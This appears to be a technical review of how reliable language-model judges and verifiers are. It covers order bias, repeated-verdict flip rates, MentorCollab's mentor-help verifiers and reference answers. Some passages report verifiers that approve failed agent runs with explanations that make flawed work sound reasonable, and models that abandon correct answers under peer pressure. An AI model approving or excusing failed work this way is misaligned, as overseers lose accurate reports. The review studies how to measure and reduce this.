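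Asking twice does not improve accuracy on its own. If the system tossed a coin for the 50 unstable pairs, it would get 25 of them right, for a total of 145 out of 200, or 72.5% again. Asking twice only shows which verdicts depend on position. Xu and colleagues also calculate how often a judge is right in at least one order, which in this example is 85%. No rule for choosing between the judge's two verdicts could do better than that. Which rule to use depends on what the system can fall back on when the verdicts differ.

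The order of the responses still affects recent judges. Subramanian tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing any text. Swapping the responses changed 38.6% of verdicts from Kev-4B, a small model, and 7.7% to 12.9% of verdicts from the strongest models. When Subramanian sent 50 identical requests again to five hosted models, the verdict stayed the same 96% to 100% of the time. A judge can repeat its verdicts almost perfectly and still depend on the order, so neither test can replace the other.

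### Asking the identical question again

The most detailed study of repeated judgments, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), is small. It used 29 tasks in ten categories, including mathematics, coding, writing and ethics. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared the same two responses to each task 50 times, one written by GPT-4o-mini and the other by GPT-4o. The responses had average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so most of the comparisons were close.

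Yagubyan defines a task's flip rate as the share of its 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. The average was 13.6%, and it was nearly the same for both judges (13.3% and 13.9%). But few tasks were near the average. The flip rate averaged 2.9% on 14 tasks, mostly factual or well defined, and 23.6% on the other 15, which included much of the coding, writing and reasoning. The highest was 56%, which could exceed 50% because the judges could also choose a tie.

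Two single runs disagree more often than this measure suggests. If 14% of the verdicts on a task are in the minority, two runs chosen at random will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). Yagubyan also varied the order of the responses from trial to trial, so position rather than chance probably caused some of the flips. Yagubyan reports a first-position bias in GPT-4o-mini, which favoured response A on 21 of the 29 tasks, but acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini had also written response A.

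To find out how many votes a stable verdict needs, Yagubyan drew smaller samples from the 50 trials and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched 86.6% of the time. Averaged over all the tasks, it took about three votes to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. The 15 unstable tasks needed 15 votes to reach 90%, and even 50 weren't enough for 95%. Eleven votes is therefore not a general rule. It is more than most easy tasks need and too few for the hard ones, and it comes from two small models made by one company, on tasks where the responses were close in quality.

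The target in that analysis is the judge's own majority verdict, which can be wrong. Suppose a judge picks the correct response 70% of the time in one pair, but in another pair picks the wrong, longer response 70% of the time. The majority of 11 votes will be correct about 92% of the time for the first pair and wrong about 92% of the time for the second. Accuracy over the two pairs together is 50% with or without voting. Voting reduces the variation in the judge's verdicts, so when the judge favors the wrong response, voting makes it choose that response more consistently.

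Xu and colleagues likewise found, in tests of six judges, that taking the majority of ten verdicts from the same judge rarely improved accuracy. Newer judges also have such biases. In Subramanian's tests, GPT-5.6 without reasoning was 11.3 percentage points less accurate when the wrong response was more elaborate. Taking more votes is unlikely to fix that.

A cheaper way to reduce flips is to set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero. When Yagubyan did this, the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four newer judges ten times each at temperature zero, all on the same cloud platform. On a set of hard prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. The cause may be how cloud servers group requests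 and round numbers, but Ayyagari didn't test this.

Most of Gemini's flips came from a small number of comparisons. In comparisons where its verdict changed at least once, its flip rate was about 40%. The flips hardly affected its ranking of ten models, and the leading group, whatever its size, was the same in all ten runs. Flips average out in a ranking like this, but a verifier's flips don't.

Repeating a prompt also can't show how much the verdict depends on the prompt's wording. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning and tried both on ten tasks. The majority verdict differed between the two prompts in 5 of 20 cases.

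### Working out the margin of error

With 200 pairs, a consistent accuracy of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The margin is much wider for small groups, such as the 42 programming pairs in *JudgeBench*, where a score of 60% is compatible with a true score of about 45% to 75%. To compare two judges, it helps to give both the same pairs and look at those that only one gets right, because differences in difficulty then cancel out.

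A common mistake is to count every verdict as a separate observation. The 200-pair example contains 400 verdicts, but the two verdicts on each pair are closely related. Treating them as independent would shrink the margin of error on the 72.5% figure from about 5.1 points to 4.4, and with 50 repetitions of each pair it would understate the margin much more. Subramanian avoids this by resampling whole prompts. The program repeatedly draws a random set of prompts, keeps all the verdicts on each prompt together, and measures how much the score varies between draws.

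Testing new pairs of responses improves an average score more than repeating the old ones, though repeats are more useful for finding out which individual verdicts are unstable. When Ayyagari used Gemini to rank ten models, four to six of the nine pairs of adjacent models were too close to separate, mainly because the number of prompts was limited. A perfectly repeatable judge would have had the same problem. Ayyagari recommends running the judge at least five times, giving an interval for the flip rate, and including results from more than one judge.

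Converting a judge's verdicts into ratings can hide uncertainty. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) asked judges to score responses on five criteria, such as correctness and style, and then give an overall verdict. GPT-4o-mini's scores on the criteria left 26% of the variation in its overall verdicts unexplained. After conversion to Elo ratings, the chess-style scores that many leaderboards use, the unexplained share was close to zero, even though the judge had not become more coherent.

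Test results also go out of date when the provider replaces the model. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates artificial conversations for testing judges, found Claude Opus 4.6 substantially more accurate than its successor, Opus 4.7. Four rewritten prompts did not close the gap.

### Looking for contradictions without labels

Many tasks have no answer key, but a designer can still check whether a judge contradicts itself. SAGE, the test suite in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts per question. SAGE measures the share of pairs on which the judge's preference changes with the order. It also checks whether the verdicts fit a single ranking, which is impossible if, for example, the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. For this, it counts the fewest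 verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

In the easy version, the six answers come from models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so this version is closer to choosing among several attempts by one model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of 13 judges, changed its preference on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones. GPT-5-Chat changed its preference on 14.3% and 43.6%, although the paper's abstract describes both judges as failing in "nearly a quarter" of hard cases.

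Gemini 2.5 Pro would have needed about 4.1 changes per hard question to make its verdicts fit a ranking. About 3.75 of those changes were needed just to make its verdicts agree across the two response orders, because they conflicted on 25% of the 15 pairs and each conflict takes at least one change to fix. So a designer who has already run an order swap would learn fairly little more from the full set of comparisons, at least for this judge.

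Some of the inconsistency seems to arise because a judge applies different criteria to different pairs. When a judge wrote one set of criteria for each question and used it for every pair, order reversals fell by 16.1% and the number of changes needed to produce a ranking fell by 11.0%. Human judges were not very consistent either. Among 20 graduate students, preferences changed with the order on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones, but different students saw the two orders, so these figures also include disagreement between people.

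Contradictions prove that some verdicts are wrong. If the correct verdicts would form a ranking, then on average at least 4.1 of Gemini's 30 verdicts per hard question must be errors. But a judge can be wrong without contradicting itself. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would make the same choice when the order is swapped, and its preferences would form a perfect ranking by length. It would get the best possible score on both measures, yet fail nearly every pair in which the better answer is shorter.

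Judges that contradict themselves less also tend to make fewer errors. On 599 labelled questions, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.89 for order reversals and 0.88 for the ranking measure (1 would be a perfect match). SAGE is therefore useful for drawing up a shortlist, and a full run costs less than $7 with an inexpensive model. It can't rule out a stable bias in any particular judge, so the final choice still needs labelled pairs.

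### Comparing responses or scoring them separately

A designer could also avoid order effects by having the judge score each response separately and choosing the one with the higher score. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), swapping the order of the responses changed 21.88% of the choices of a judge that compared them, but only 0.19% of the choices of a reward model that scored them one at a time.

Whether separate scoring is also more accurate depends on the pairs. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and on 319 adversarial pairs, in which the worse response looks good but doesn't follow the instruction. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each of four judges from the paper agreed with the human label.

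| Judge | Adversarial, scored separately | Adversarial, compared | Ordinary, scored separately | Ordinary, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

Jeong and colleagues think a direct comparison draws the judge's attention to surface differences, such as which response is more fluent. In 64 of 100 wrong verdicts they examined, the judge correctly described the worse response's weaknesses in its explanation but chose that response anyway. When the responses are more evenly matched on the surface, seeing both gives the judge useful context. A fifth judge, Llama-3.1-8B, did better on both kinds of pair when it scored each response separately.

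Ties may partly explain the advantage of comparison on ordinary pairs. On those pairs, Jeong and colleagues used the judge's scores directly, and two good responses can easily both get an 8 even when the human label marks one as better. On the adversarial pairs, they weighted each possible score by its probability, which produces finer scores and fewer ties.

In a combined method called PREPAIR, the judge first analyses each response without seeing the other, then reads both analyses and chooses. On the adversarial pairs, this raised the average accuracy of six judges from 59.5% to 70.6%. Llama-3.1-8B gained 22 points, but GPT-4o gained only 0.3 and was still slightly less accurate than when it scored each response separately. On ordinary pairs, PREPAIR made little difference to GPT-4o's accuracy and lowered GPT-4o-mini's by about three points.

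The trap seems to matter less for stronger judges. In the table, the benefit of separate scoring on adversarial pairs shrinks from 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o. Subramanian found a similar pattern in 2026, when decision models answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each response separately. On a benchmark that includes those adversarial pairs, the checklist raised the accuracy of four weaker models by 8 to 17 points. For the five strongest models, it was significantly better than direct comparison in only one case across all the benchmarks. Decision models don't write out their reasoning, so the result may not carry over to judges that do.

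Scoring each response separately also has problems. The two responses in Yagubyan's tasks differed by only 0.19 points on average for one judge and 0.36 for the other, while a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The higher of two single scores is therefore very weak evidence that a response is better. Scores also conflict with direct comparisons more often when the answers are close in quality. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, GPT-5-Chat's scores matched its direct comparisons 77.7% of the time on the easy answers and 41.5% on the hard ones.

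Comparing two answers in both orders is a reasonable default for a strong judge. Analyzing each answer separately is worth trying with a small judge, or when one source tends to produce polished but wrong answers. It also saves more work as the number of candidates grows, since six answers need only six scores but 30 verdicts if the judge compares every pair in both orders.

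## Letting a verifier accept or reject another model's help

The tests so far have used complete responses, but some systems have to choose while an answer is still half written, before anyone can mark either option right or wrong. In MentorCollab, for example, a small generator can take short continuations from a larger mentor. With the same kind of verifier, the mentor's help raised one model's score by about half and lowered another's by more than ten percentage points.

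### How MentorCollab asks for help

At each position in the generator's answer, the program consults the mentor with 25% probability. If the two models' next words differ, each writes a short piece of text, and a verifier picks which piece the answer continues from.

In an invented example, a train leaves at 3:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. The generator has written "95 minutes is 1 hour and". It continues "25 minutes, so the train arrives at 5:05." The mentor instead continues "35 minutes. Let me double-check that: 60 plus 35 is". The mentor is right (the train arrives at 5:15), but its piece stops before giving an arrival time, while the generator's piece looks finished. A verifier that picks the generator's piece commits a wrongful dismissal.

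With Qwen3-8B-Base as generator and Qwen3-14B as mentor, Wang and colleagues found that the verifier reached a verdict at about 5% of all positions and chose the mentor at about 2%. It therefore accepted roughly two in five of the mentor's offers, but this rate doesn't show how many it should have accepted. Longer pieces gave the verifier more information but did not consistently improve accuracy, and pieces of 4 to 8 tokens were often enough.

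The program picks positions at random, so it also interrupts the generator where the generator was working well. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation.

### A prompted verifier and a trained one

The first verifier is the generator, which chooses between two pieces, labeled A and B, without being told which model wrote each. The style of a piece can still reveal which model wrote it, since large reasoning models often write phrases like "Wait" or "Okay, so". The order of the two pieces should be random.

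The second verifier is a small classifier, trained separately for each generator. It maps the generator's hidden state, the long list of numbers representing the text the generator has read so far, to a number between 0 and 1. The system takes the mentor's piece if that number is above 0.5. Wang and colleagues say the hidden state comes from the "decision point". If that means before the generator has read the two pieces, the classifier can't compare them. It can only estimate whether the generator needs help at that point, so it would accept good and bad help equally often.

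A small trained component can also judge the text itself. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) describes one, built on the generator's own network, that accepts or rejects each reasoning step the generator proposes. After a rejection, the generator tries again from the same point. This method was the most accurate of the step-by-step methods compared for all three generators, but the steps came from the generator itself, not from a mentor.

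### Results that point both ways

Wang and colleagues tested five generators with three mentors each and cut off every answer at 512 tokens. The table gives some of the results in percent, with ranges covering the three mentors. MATH consists of competition problems. The commonsense test has 241 puzzles where the task is to identify the most plausible culprit in a crime.

| Test and generator | Alone | Prompted verifier | Trained verifier |
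|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma-3-4B | 14.2 | 14.6–15.8 | 20.8–22.0 |
| MATH, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 26.0 | 27.8–30.0 | 31.0–33.2 |
| MATH, Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.6 | 40.2–45.8 | 42.4–46.8 |
| Commonsense, Gemma-3-4B | 24.07 | 19.09–23.24 | 23.24–26.97 |
| Commonsense, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.11 | 47.72–50.21 | 38.17–42.74 |

The trained verifier clearly helped Gemma on MATH, but the prompted verifier's gain of 0.4 to 1.6 points is too small to mean much. Every MATH score is a multiple of 0.2 points, which suggests a sample of 500 problems, so that gain is only two to eight problems. With the trained verifier, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct gained 5 to 7 points on MATH but lost 10 to 15 on the commonsense puzzles. One reason may be that the classifier for the puzzles was trained on a different test, a set of graduate-level knowledge questions.

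The paper's main result is an improvement in 12 of 15 settings, each pairing a generator with a test. If we average its results over the three mentors, the prompted verifier improves performance in 8 settings and the trained one in 11. The count of 12 seems to come from using the better verifier in each setting. A designer has to choose a verifier before seeing the scores, so 11 is the fairer number.

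The mentors did very badly by themselves. On MATH, Qwen3-14B scored 1.8% and Qwen3-32B 3.2%, far below the small models they were meant to guide. Both are reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, and they often reached the 512-token limit first. In one example from the paper, the mentor had already found the correct answer, 34, and was checking it again when its text was cut off. The scores therefore mostly reflect how rarely the mentors finished. A mentor can still write a useful 16-token piece, because the piece doesn't have to reach an answer. But the mentor's rechecking can lead the generator to recheck too, and then the generator also runs out of tokens. If longer answers are practical, it makes sense to first test the mentor alone without the tight limit, since it may not need the small model.

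### Inserting the mentor's text without a check

To test whether the verifier helped, Wang and colleagues also inserted the mentor's pieces without any check. For Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH, skipping the check was much worse than using the verifier, especially when the program consulted the mentor often. For the weaker Llama3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, the verifier sometimes hurt performance by rejecting pieces that would have helped. Every generator did worse when the mentor was used very often.

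This fits the gain formulas. A weak generator gets few questions right, so guidance can correct many answers and spoil only a few, and it is hard to do better than always accepting it. With a strong generator, guidance can spoil more answers because more of them are already right.

An older method called Nudging hands over to the mentor whenever the generator is unsure, without checking the mentor's output. Its results in the same tests give a rough idea of how much unchecked help can change a score. Qwen3-8B-Base's MATH score fell from 43.6% to between 14.4% and 26.4%, while Llama3.1-8B's rose from 12.2% to between 13.2% and 17.8%. Gemma's score also fell, so unchecked help isn't safe just because the generator is weak.

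Two other papers support the general pattern. *COMED* (2026) counts how often discussion with other models turns a wrong answer right and a right one wrong. For the stronger of its two models, a medical specialist, harmful changes were slightly more common than helpful ones. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how nine models' responses to suggested answers depend on how well they would do unaided. The same source could help a model on questions it found hard and harm it on questions it found easy. No rule based only on the source's reliability was best for any of the nine, so knowing that a mentor is right 80% of the time isn't enough to decide whether to follow its advice on a given question.

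Sometimes it's better to improve the model giving help than to add a verifier. In *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a small advisor model commented on GPT-4.1 mini's first attempt at a tax calculation, and GPT-4.1 mini then revised its answer. An untrained advisor's comments lowered accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%. After training that rewarded the advisor whenever the revised answer was correct, its comments instead raised accuracy to 76.8%, without a verifier. The test set had only 25 tax problems, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

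### What final accuracy can and cannot reveal

Wang and colleagues scored final answers. They did not label the verifier's individual verdicts as right or wrong, so their results only suggest where it wrongly trusted or dismissed the other model's help.

The models always picked their most probable next word, so a verifier that rejected every piece would have reproduced the generator's own answer exactly. A score below the generator's own must therefore come from text that the verifier accepted. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 53.11% to 42.74% or lower with each mentor, so accepted text had spoiled at least 25 of the 241 answers each time. This is good evidence of wrongful trust, but it doesn't show which verdict was at fault, since an answer can involve ten or more verdicts. The accepted text may have contained a mistake, or it may have been correct but so long that it left too little room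 to finish the answer.

Wrongful rejections are harder to detect, because the answer stays wrong whether the verifier rejects a piece that would have corrected it or the mentor has nothing useful to offer. The unverified runs offer some evidence of them, since a weak generator that does better without the verifier must have been losing useful help to it. Models' tendency to accept their own errors also suggests that verifiers wrongly reject help. But Gemma could also have made its tiny gain with the prompted verifier by picking letters almost at random.

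The classifier's training data may have made wrongful trust more likely. Wang and colleagues ran the system with the prompted verifier and kept the questions that the generator got wrong alone and the system got right. The system got each of these right because it accepted help at least once. The classifier was therefore never trained on cases where the mentor's help spoiled an answer that the generator would have got right alone, and it may lean towards accepting help when the generator is already on the right track.

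This is an inference, and the evidence for it is mixed. The two generators with the best unaided commonsense scores, Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, lost more with the trained verifier than with the prompted one, on average across the mentors. But the change of subject could also explain that. Wang and colleagues balanced the training data so that the mentor's piece was the right choice in about half the examples, which should keep the verifier from simply learning to always accept. The same kind of classifier also seemed too cautious with weak generators on MATH. Retraining it with some questions where guidance had made the answer wrong would test the inference directly.

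### Verifiers that agree too easily

In other systems, the verifier sees one piece of work and has to approve or reject it. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) studied this using agents, which are models that carry out a task by taking actions such as clicking through a website. The verifiers read about 1,300 records of agents shopping online or using desktop software, and judged whether each agent had completed its task. They approved the work far too often, a tendency Andrade and colleagues call *agreement bias*. They also wrote explanations that made flawed work sound reasonable.

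Majority voting didn't help, because a single verdict on a failed web task was right only 48% of the time. Using a verifier from a different model family didn't remove the bias either. The bias was worse when the verifier had to choose between "success" and "failure" than when it could also answer "partial success".

Their remedy, *self-grounded verification*, has two steps. The model first gets only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what doing the task well would involve. Then it reads the full record and judges it using that description. For a request to buy the cheapest phone case, the description might include sorting by price, and the verifier would then detect that the agent just bought the first result. The table gives acceptance rates in percent before and after the change.

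| Verifier | Accepts successful runs | Accepts failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96 → 92 | 60 → 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 → 88 | 45 → 24 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 86 → 85 | 22 → 13 |

All three verifiers rejected failed runs more often, and successful runs slightly more often. On the web tasks, where the agent succeeded 47% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash's approval rates imply that successful runs rose from about 60% to 72% of the runs it approved.

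This resembles the advice to solve the problem first, which backfired on medical images. The difference may be that the first step here produces general expectations rather than a rival answer, so there is less chance of repeating a specific mistake, but that explanation is untested.

Self-grounded verification also helped while agents were still working. On the web tasks, an agent completed 45% without a verifier, 46% with an ordinary one and 54% with self-grounded verification, which raised token use to 2.2 times the original. On a two-part robot task, the ordinary verifier lowered full completion from 24% to 16%, while self-grounded verification raised it to 32%.

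Stricter verification caused surprisingly few failures. The verifier wrongly rejected the agent's work on 7.4% of the web tasks, but only 0.8% of all tasks failed as a result, because an agent whose work is rejected can check it again and carry on. MentorCollab discards a rejected piece of help, although the mentor may get another chance later in the answer. The harm from a wrongful rejection therefore depends a lot on whether the system can reconsider the help it rejected.

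Many verifiers are lenient, but not all. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in training, cites one language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong mathematics answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. It also cites a specialised scoring model that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a verifier checking agent runs on retail tasks accepted 54 of 137 failed runs and rejected 16 of 92 correct ones.

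The wording of the question probably matters here. A model inclined to agree will say yes to "Is this help good?" There is no agreeable answer to "Option A or B?", so agreement bias shouldn't favour the mentor in MentorCollab's blind choice. Nobody seems to have compared the two wordings on the same offers of help, though the experiment would take little effort.

### Deciding whether a check is worth its cost

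Using a verifier takes time and tokens, and sometimes its verdict can't change the outcome. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested how well seven recent models judge when checking is worthwhile. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an unreliable partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check it or do it another way. Each scenario includes every cost and probability, so they could calculate the best choice exactly.

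GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice 99.0% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, did so 80.9% of the time. Sol got all three decisions right in 96.9% of scenarios, and Haiku in 58.3%.

Many of the errors were tests that cost more than they were expected to save. In one scenario, testing a colleague's work cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, yet every model except Sol ran the test. Across 32 scenarios where the best first move was not to test, Claude Sonnet 5 tested in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. The models ran 108 unnecessary tests in total, 61 of which could not have reduced later costs at all. Some models also skipped tests that were worth running, including Haiku, which skipped 8 of 42.

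Chu and Huang then told the models the exact probability that each partner was reliable, in a subset of 24 scenarios. This corrected some decisions and made others wrong. Haiku fixed six of its eight errors but made five new ones, so counting only the corrections would overstate how much the information helped.

These scenarios test whether a model can reason from stated reliabilities. Real partners don't come with stated reliabilities, so a verifier in a system like MentorCollab has to recognise bad help from the text. The benchmark is more relevant to the earlier decision about whether to consult the mentor at all, which random probing leaves to chance.

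### Studies that label each decision

A few studies record whether a model was right or wrong to accept help, mostly when the help was a complete answer. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model then saw the answers of six invented peers and answered again. The table shows the results when all six peers agreed.

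| Model | Wrong answers corrected when peers were right | Right answers abandoned when peers were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.2% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0% | 79.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.9% | 61.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.0% | 18.4% |

These figures correspond roughly to *aₕ* and *aₘ*. Three of the four models gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Qwen and Gemma did little verifying. On the earlier invented set, with 150 corrections and 50 spoiled answers, Qwen's rates would give about 650 right answers, the same as accepting everything. Gemma's would give about 548, slightly fewer than the 550 from accepting nothing.

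The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the questions they first got wrong were probably harder, and the peers gave only a letter with no reasons. Some changes also had little to do with the peers, since Mistral changed 44.3% of its answers even when all six peers said they were unsure. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) shows a clearer link between another model's message and the changed answer. In 49 of the 51 cases where a model abandoned a correct answer after reading such a message, it adopted the specific wrong answer in the message.

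Giving reasons doesn't solve the problem. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examines 487 cases in which a model adopted a peer's answer only after reading the peer's full reasoning. In 146 cases a wrong answer became right, in 166 a right answer became wrong, and in 175 one wrong answer replaced another. Because the model accepted the peer's answer in every case, these results provide no evidence about wrongful dismissal.

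Qu and colleagues also tried two common fixes. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful changes only when all the peers were wrong. Asking the model to reflect before its final answer made it less likely to change its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

The closest precedent for help in the middle of an answer is *R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025), which also combines a small and a large model. To build its training data, *R2R* found every point where a 1.5-billion-parameter model would have chosen a different next token from a 32-billion-parameter one. The large model then continued from the small model's token to the end of the sentence, and a third model compared the result with the large model's original sentence. The two models differed on about 11% of 7.6 million tokens, and in slightly over half of those cases the difference didn't matter, as with "Let us" and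 "let's".

R2R's labels can't separate the two errors, because R2R uses the large model's path as the correct one. Any meaningful departure from that path counts as the small model's error, even if the large model was wrong. The large model also writes both continuations in R2R, whereas in MentorCollab the small model has to use the help it gets.

### A log that separates the two errors

A designer can get the missing labels by saving both pieces at every verdict, finishing the answer from each, and scoring both results. Each entry in the log needs:

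- the question and the text written so far
- both pieces, and which one was option A
- the verdict, with the classifier's score if there is one
- the final answer reached from each piece, and whether it is correct
- whether either answer ran out of tokens

Here is an invented log. The first row is the train problem.

| Verdict | From the generator's piece | From the mentor's piece | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
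| Generator | 5:05, wrong | 5:15, right | Wrongful dismissal |
| Mentor | Right | Ran out of tokens | Wrongful trust |
| Mentor | Wrong | Right | Correct acceptance |
| Generator | Right | Wrong | Correct rejection |
| Generator | Right | Right | Not decisive |

The decisive entries give *aₕ* and *aₘ*, though many entries will probably not be decisive.

The generator should finish both answers without further help, so that any difference between them comes from the one verdict. In the live system, later help might repair a bad choice or damage a good one, and a second set of completions with the mentor switched on would measure that effect. If the models sample their words at random, the generator should complete each piece several times, and the designer should compare how often each piece leads to a right answer.

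Finishing the rejected options takes a manageable amount of computation. A 300-token answer with a verdict at 5% of positions has 15 verdicts. Finishing the rejected option takes perhaps 150 tokens from the small model each time, or 2,250 in all. R2R's developers judged that full completions would take too much computation for millions of labels, but an audit needs far fewer. Checking one randomly chosen verdict per question is enough, and it avoids counting 15 closely related verdicts as separate evidence.

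The designer can also use the log to adjust the trained verifier. MentorCollab accepts the mentor's piece when the classifier's score is above 0.5, but another cutoff may work better for a particular generator and mentor. Using the logged scores and both outcomes, the designer can count the wrongful dismissals and wrongful trusts that other cutoffs would have produced, choose one, and check it on new questions.

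## Giving the judge a reference answer or a second opinion

MentorCollab's mentor helps write the answer, but a designer can also guide the judge with a reference answer, a rubric (a list of criteria) or an objection to its verdict. For the invented Jupiter pair, the reference might read "Jupiter, just under ten hours". One criterion in the rubric might be that each response gives the length of a day, not of a year. The objection, sent after the verdict, might read "Are you sure? I think response A is better."

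A reference answer, a rubric or an objection can also cause an error the judge would not have made alone. If the reference is wrong, the judge may reject a correct response for not matching it. If the rubric leaves out something important, the judge may overlook it too. Even an objection that contains no information can lead the judge to abandon a correct verdict.

### How much a reference answer helps

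*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) compares how judges marked answers about perovskite solar cells when they had the answer key and when they didn't. The table gives percentages.

| Judge | Verdicts correct, with key | Verdicts correct, without | Wrong answers accepted, with key | Wrong answers accepted, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.4 | 84.9 | 0.1 | 11.1 |
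| Qwen3-14B | 88.4 | 55.2 | 10.3 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0 | 49.2 | 17.0 | 58.0 |

The 84.9% is only about five points above the score a judge would get by rejecting every answer, since the error rates imply that about a fifth of the answers were correct. Without the answer key, Qwen3-8B accepted 62.1% of the answers.

These judges marked one answer at a time. The earlier forecast for pairs, ½ + ½(*t* − *f*), suggests that Claude Opus 5.5 would pick the correct response in about 79% of decisive pairs without the key and 99% with it. For Qwen3-8B, the forecasts are about 60% and 88%. A judge without a key may do better than forecast on real pairs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) attributes part of the leniency to seeing each response in isolation, where most responses look good.

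*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) reports the same leniency in tests across three languages. Kranti and Vajjala first measured what each judge knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference and where it appeared. Without a reference, the judges gave credit to too many wrong answers. Adding one changed as many as 85% of the correct-or-incorrect decisions in some settings, and on a subset with human labels, the changes generally brought the judges closer to the human view. The 85% is the extreme case, so it can't be used to estimate the effect on a typical judge. Kranti and Vajjala recommend trying any judge with references on a sample before using it without them.

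A reference answer matters most when the judge couldn't have answered the question itself. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions with worked answers, added 40 corrected mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and collected expert labels for 1,200 responses. Judges then chose between a correct and an incorrect response in each of 604 pairs. The table shows their agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

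| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Writing its own reference answer improved each judge's verdicts on questions it could answer correctly and made them worse on the rest. Solving the question before comparing the responses caused the same problem on the medical images.

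An expert doesn't have to write the reference, but somebody should check it. GPT-4o's human-checked answers raised average agreement from 0.46 to 0.61 on questions it could answer, compared with 0.69 for expert references. Krumdick and colleagues also reviewed the 40 unchecked references that GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench questions and found wrong answers or invalid reasoning in 15 of them.

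### When there are many good answers

A correct reference can still mislead judges if other answers are equally acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked judges to find errors in news summaries. Showing the judges the original article raised the share of their complaints that pointed to real errors. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain, probably because the judges treated harmless differences from the reference as mistakes.

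When a response should be based on a document, the judge needs to see that document too. In one case from the paper, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a model replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't include the cost. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

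On a benchmark of claims with source texts, providing the source raised balanced accuracy from 57–59% to 78–80% for three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. Even the worst judge with the source did much better than the best judge without it. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, a judge found 98% as many of the real errors as it did with the full text. A plausible document of the same length but on the wrong subject made false complaints more common.

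### What a rubric adds

A rubric is more useful when the judge knows the facts but not the designer's standards. Jayarao and colleagues gave small Qwen3 judges either a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a rubric for the type of task. Separately, they let the judges reason at length with no guidance. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over both orders of the two responses.

| Judge and task | No guidance | Reference | Rubric | Long reasoning |
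|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, safety | 71.6 | 67.9 | 84.5 | 71.7 |
| 1.7B, reasoning tasks | 65.8 | 74.4 | 63.4 | 86.9 |
| 4B, safety | 84.2 | 90.0 | 95.3 | 87.7 |
| 4B, reasoning tasks | 77.1 | 85.7 | 78.5 | 96.1 |

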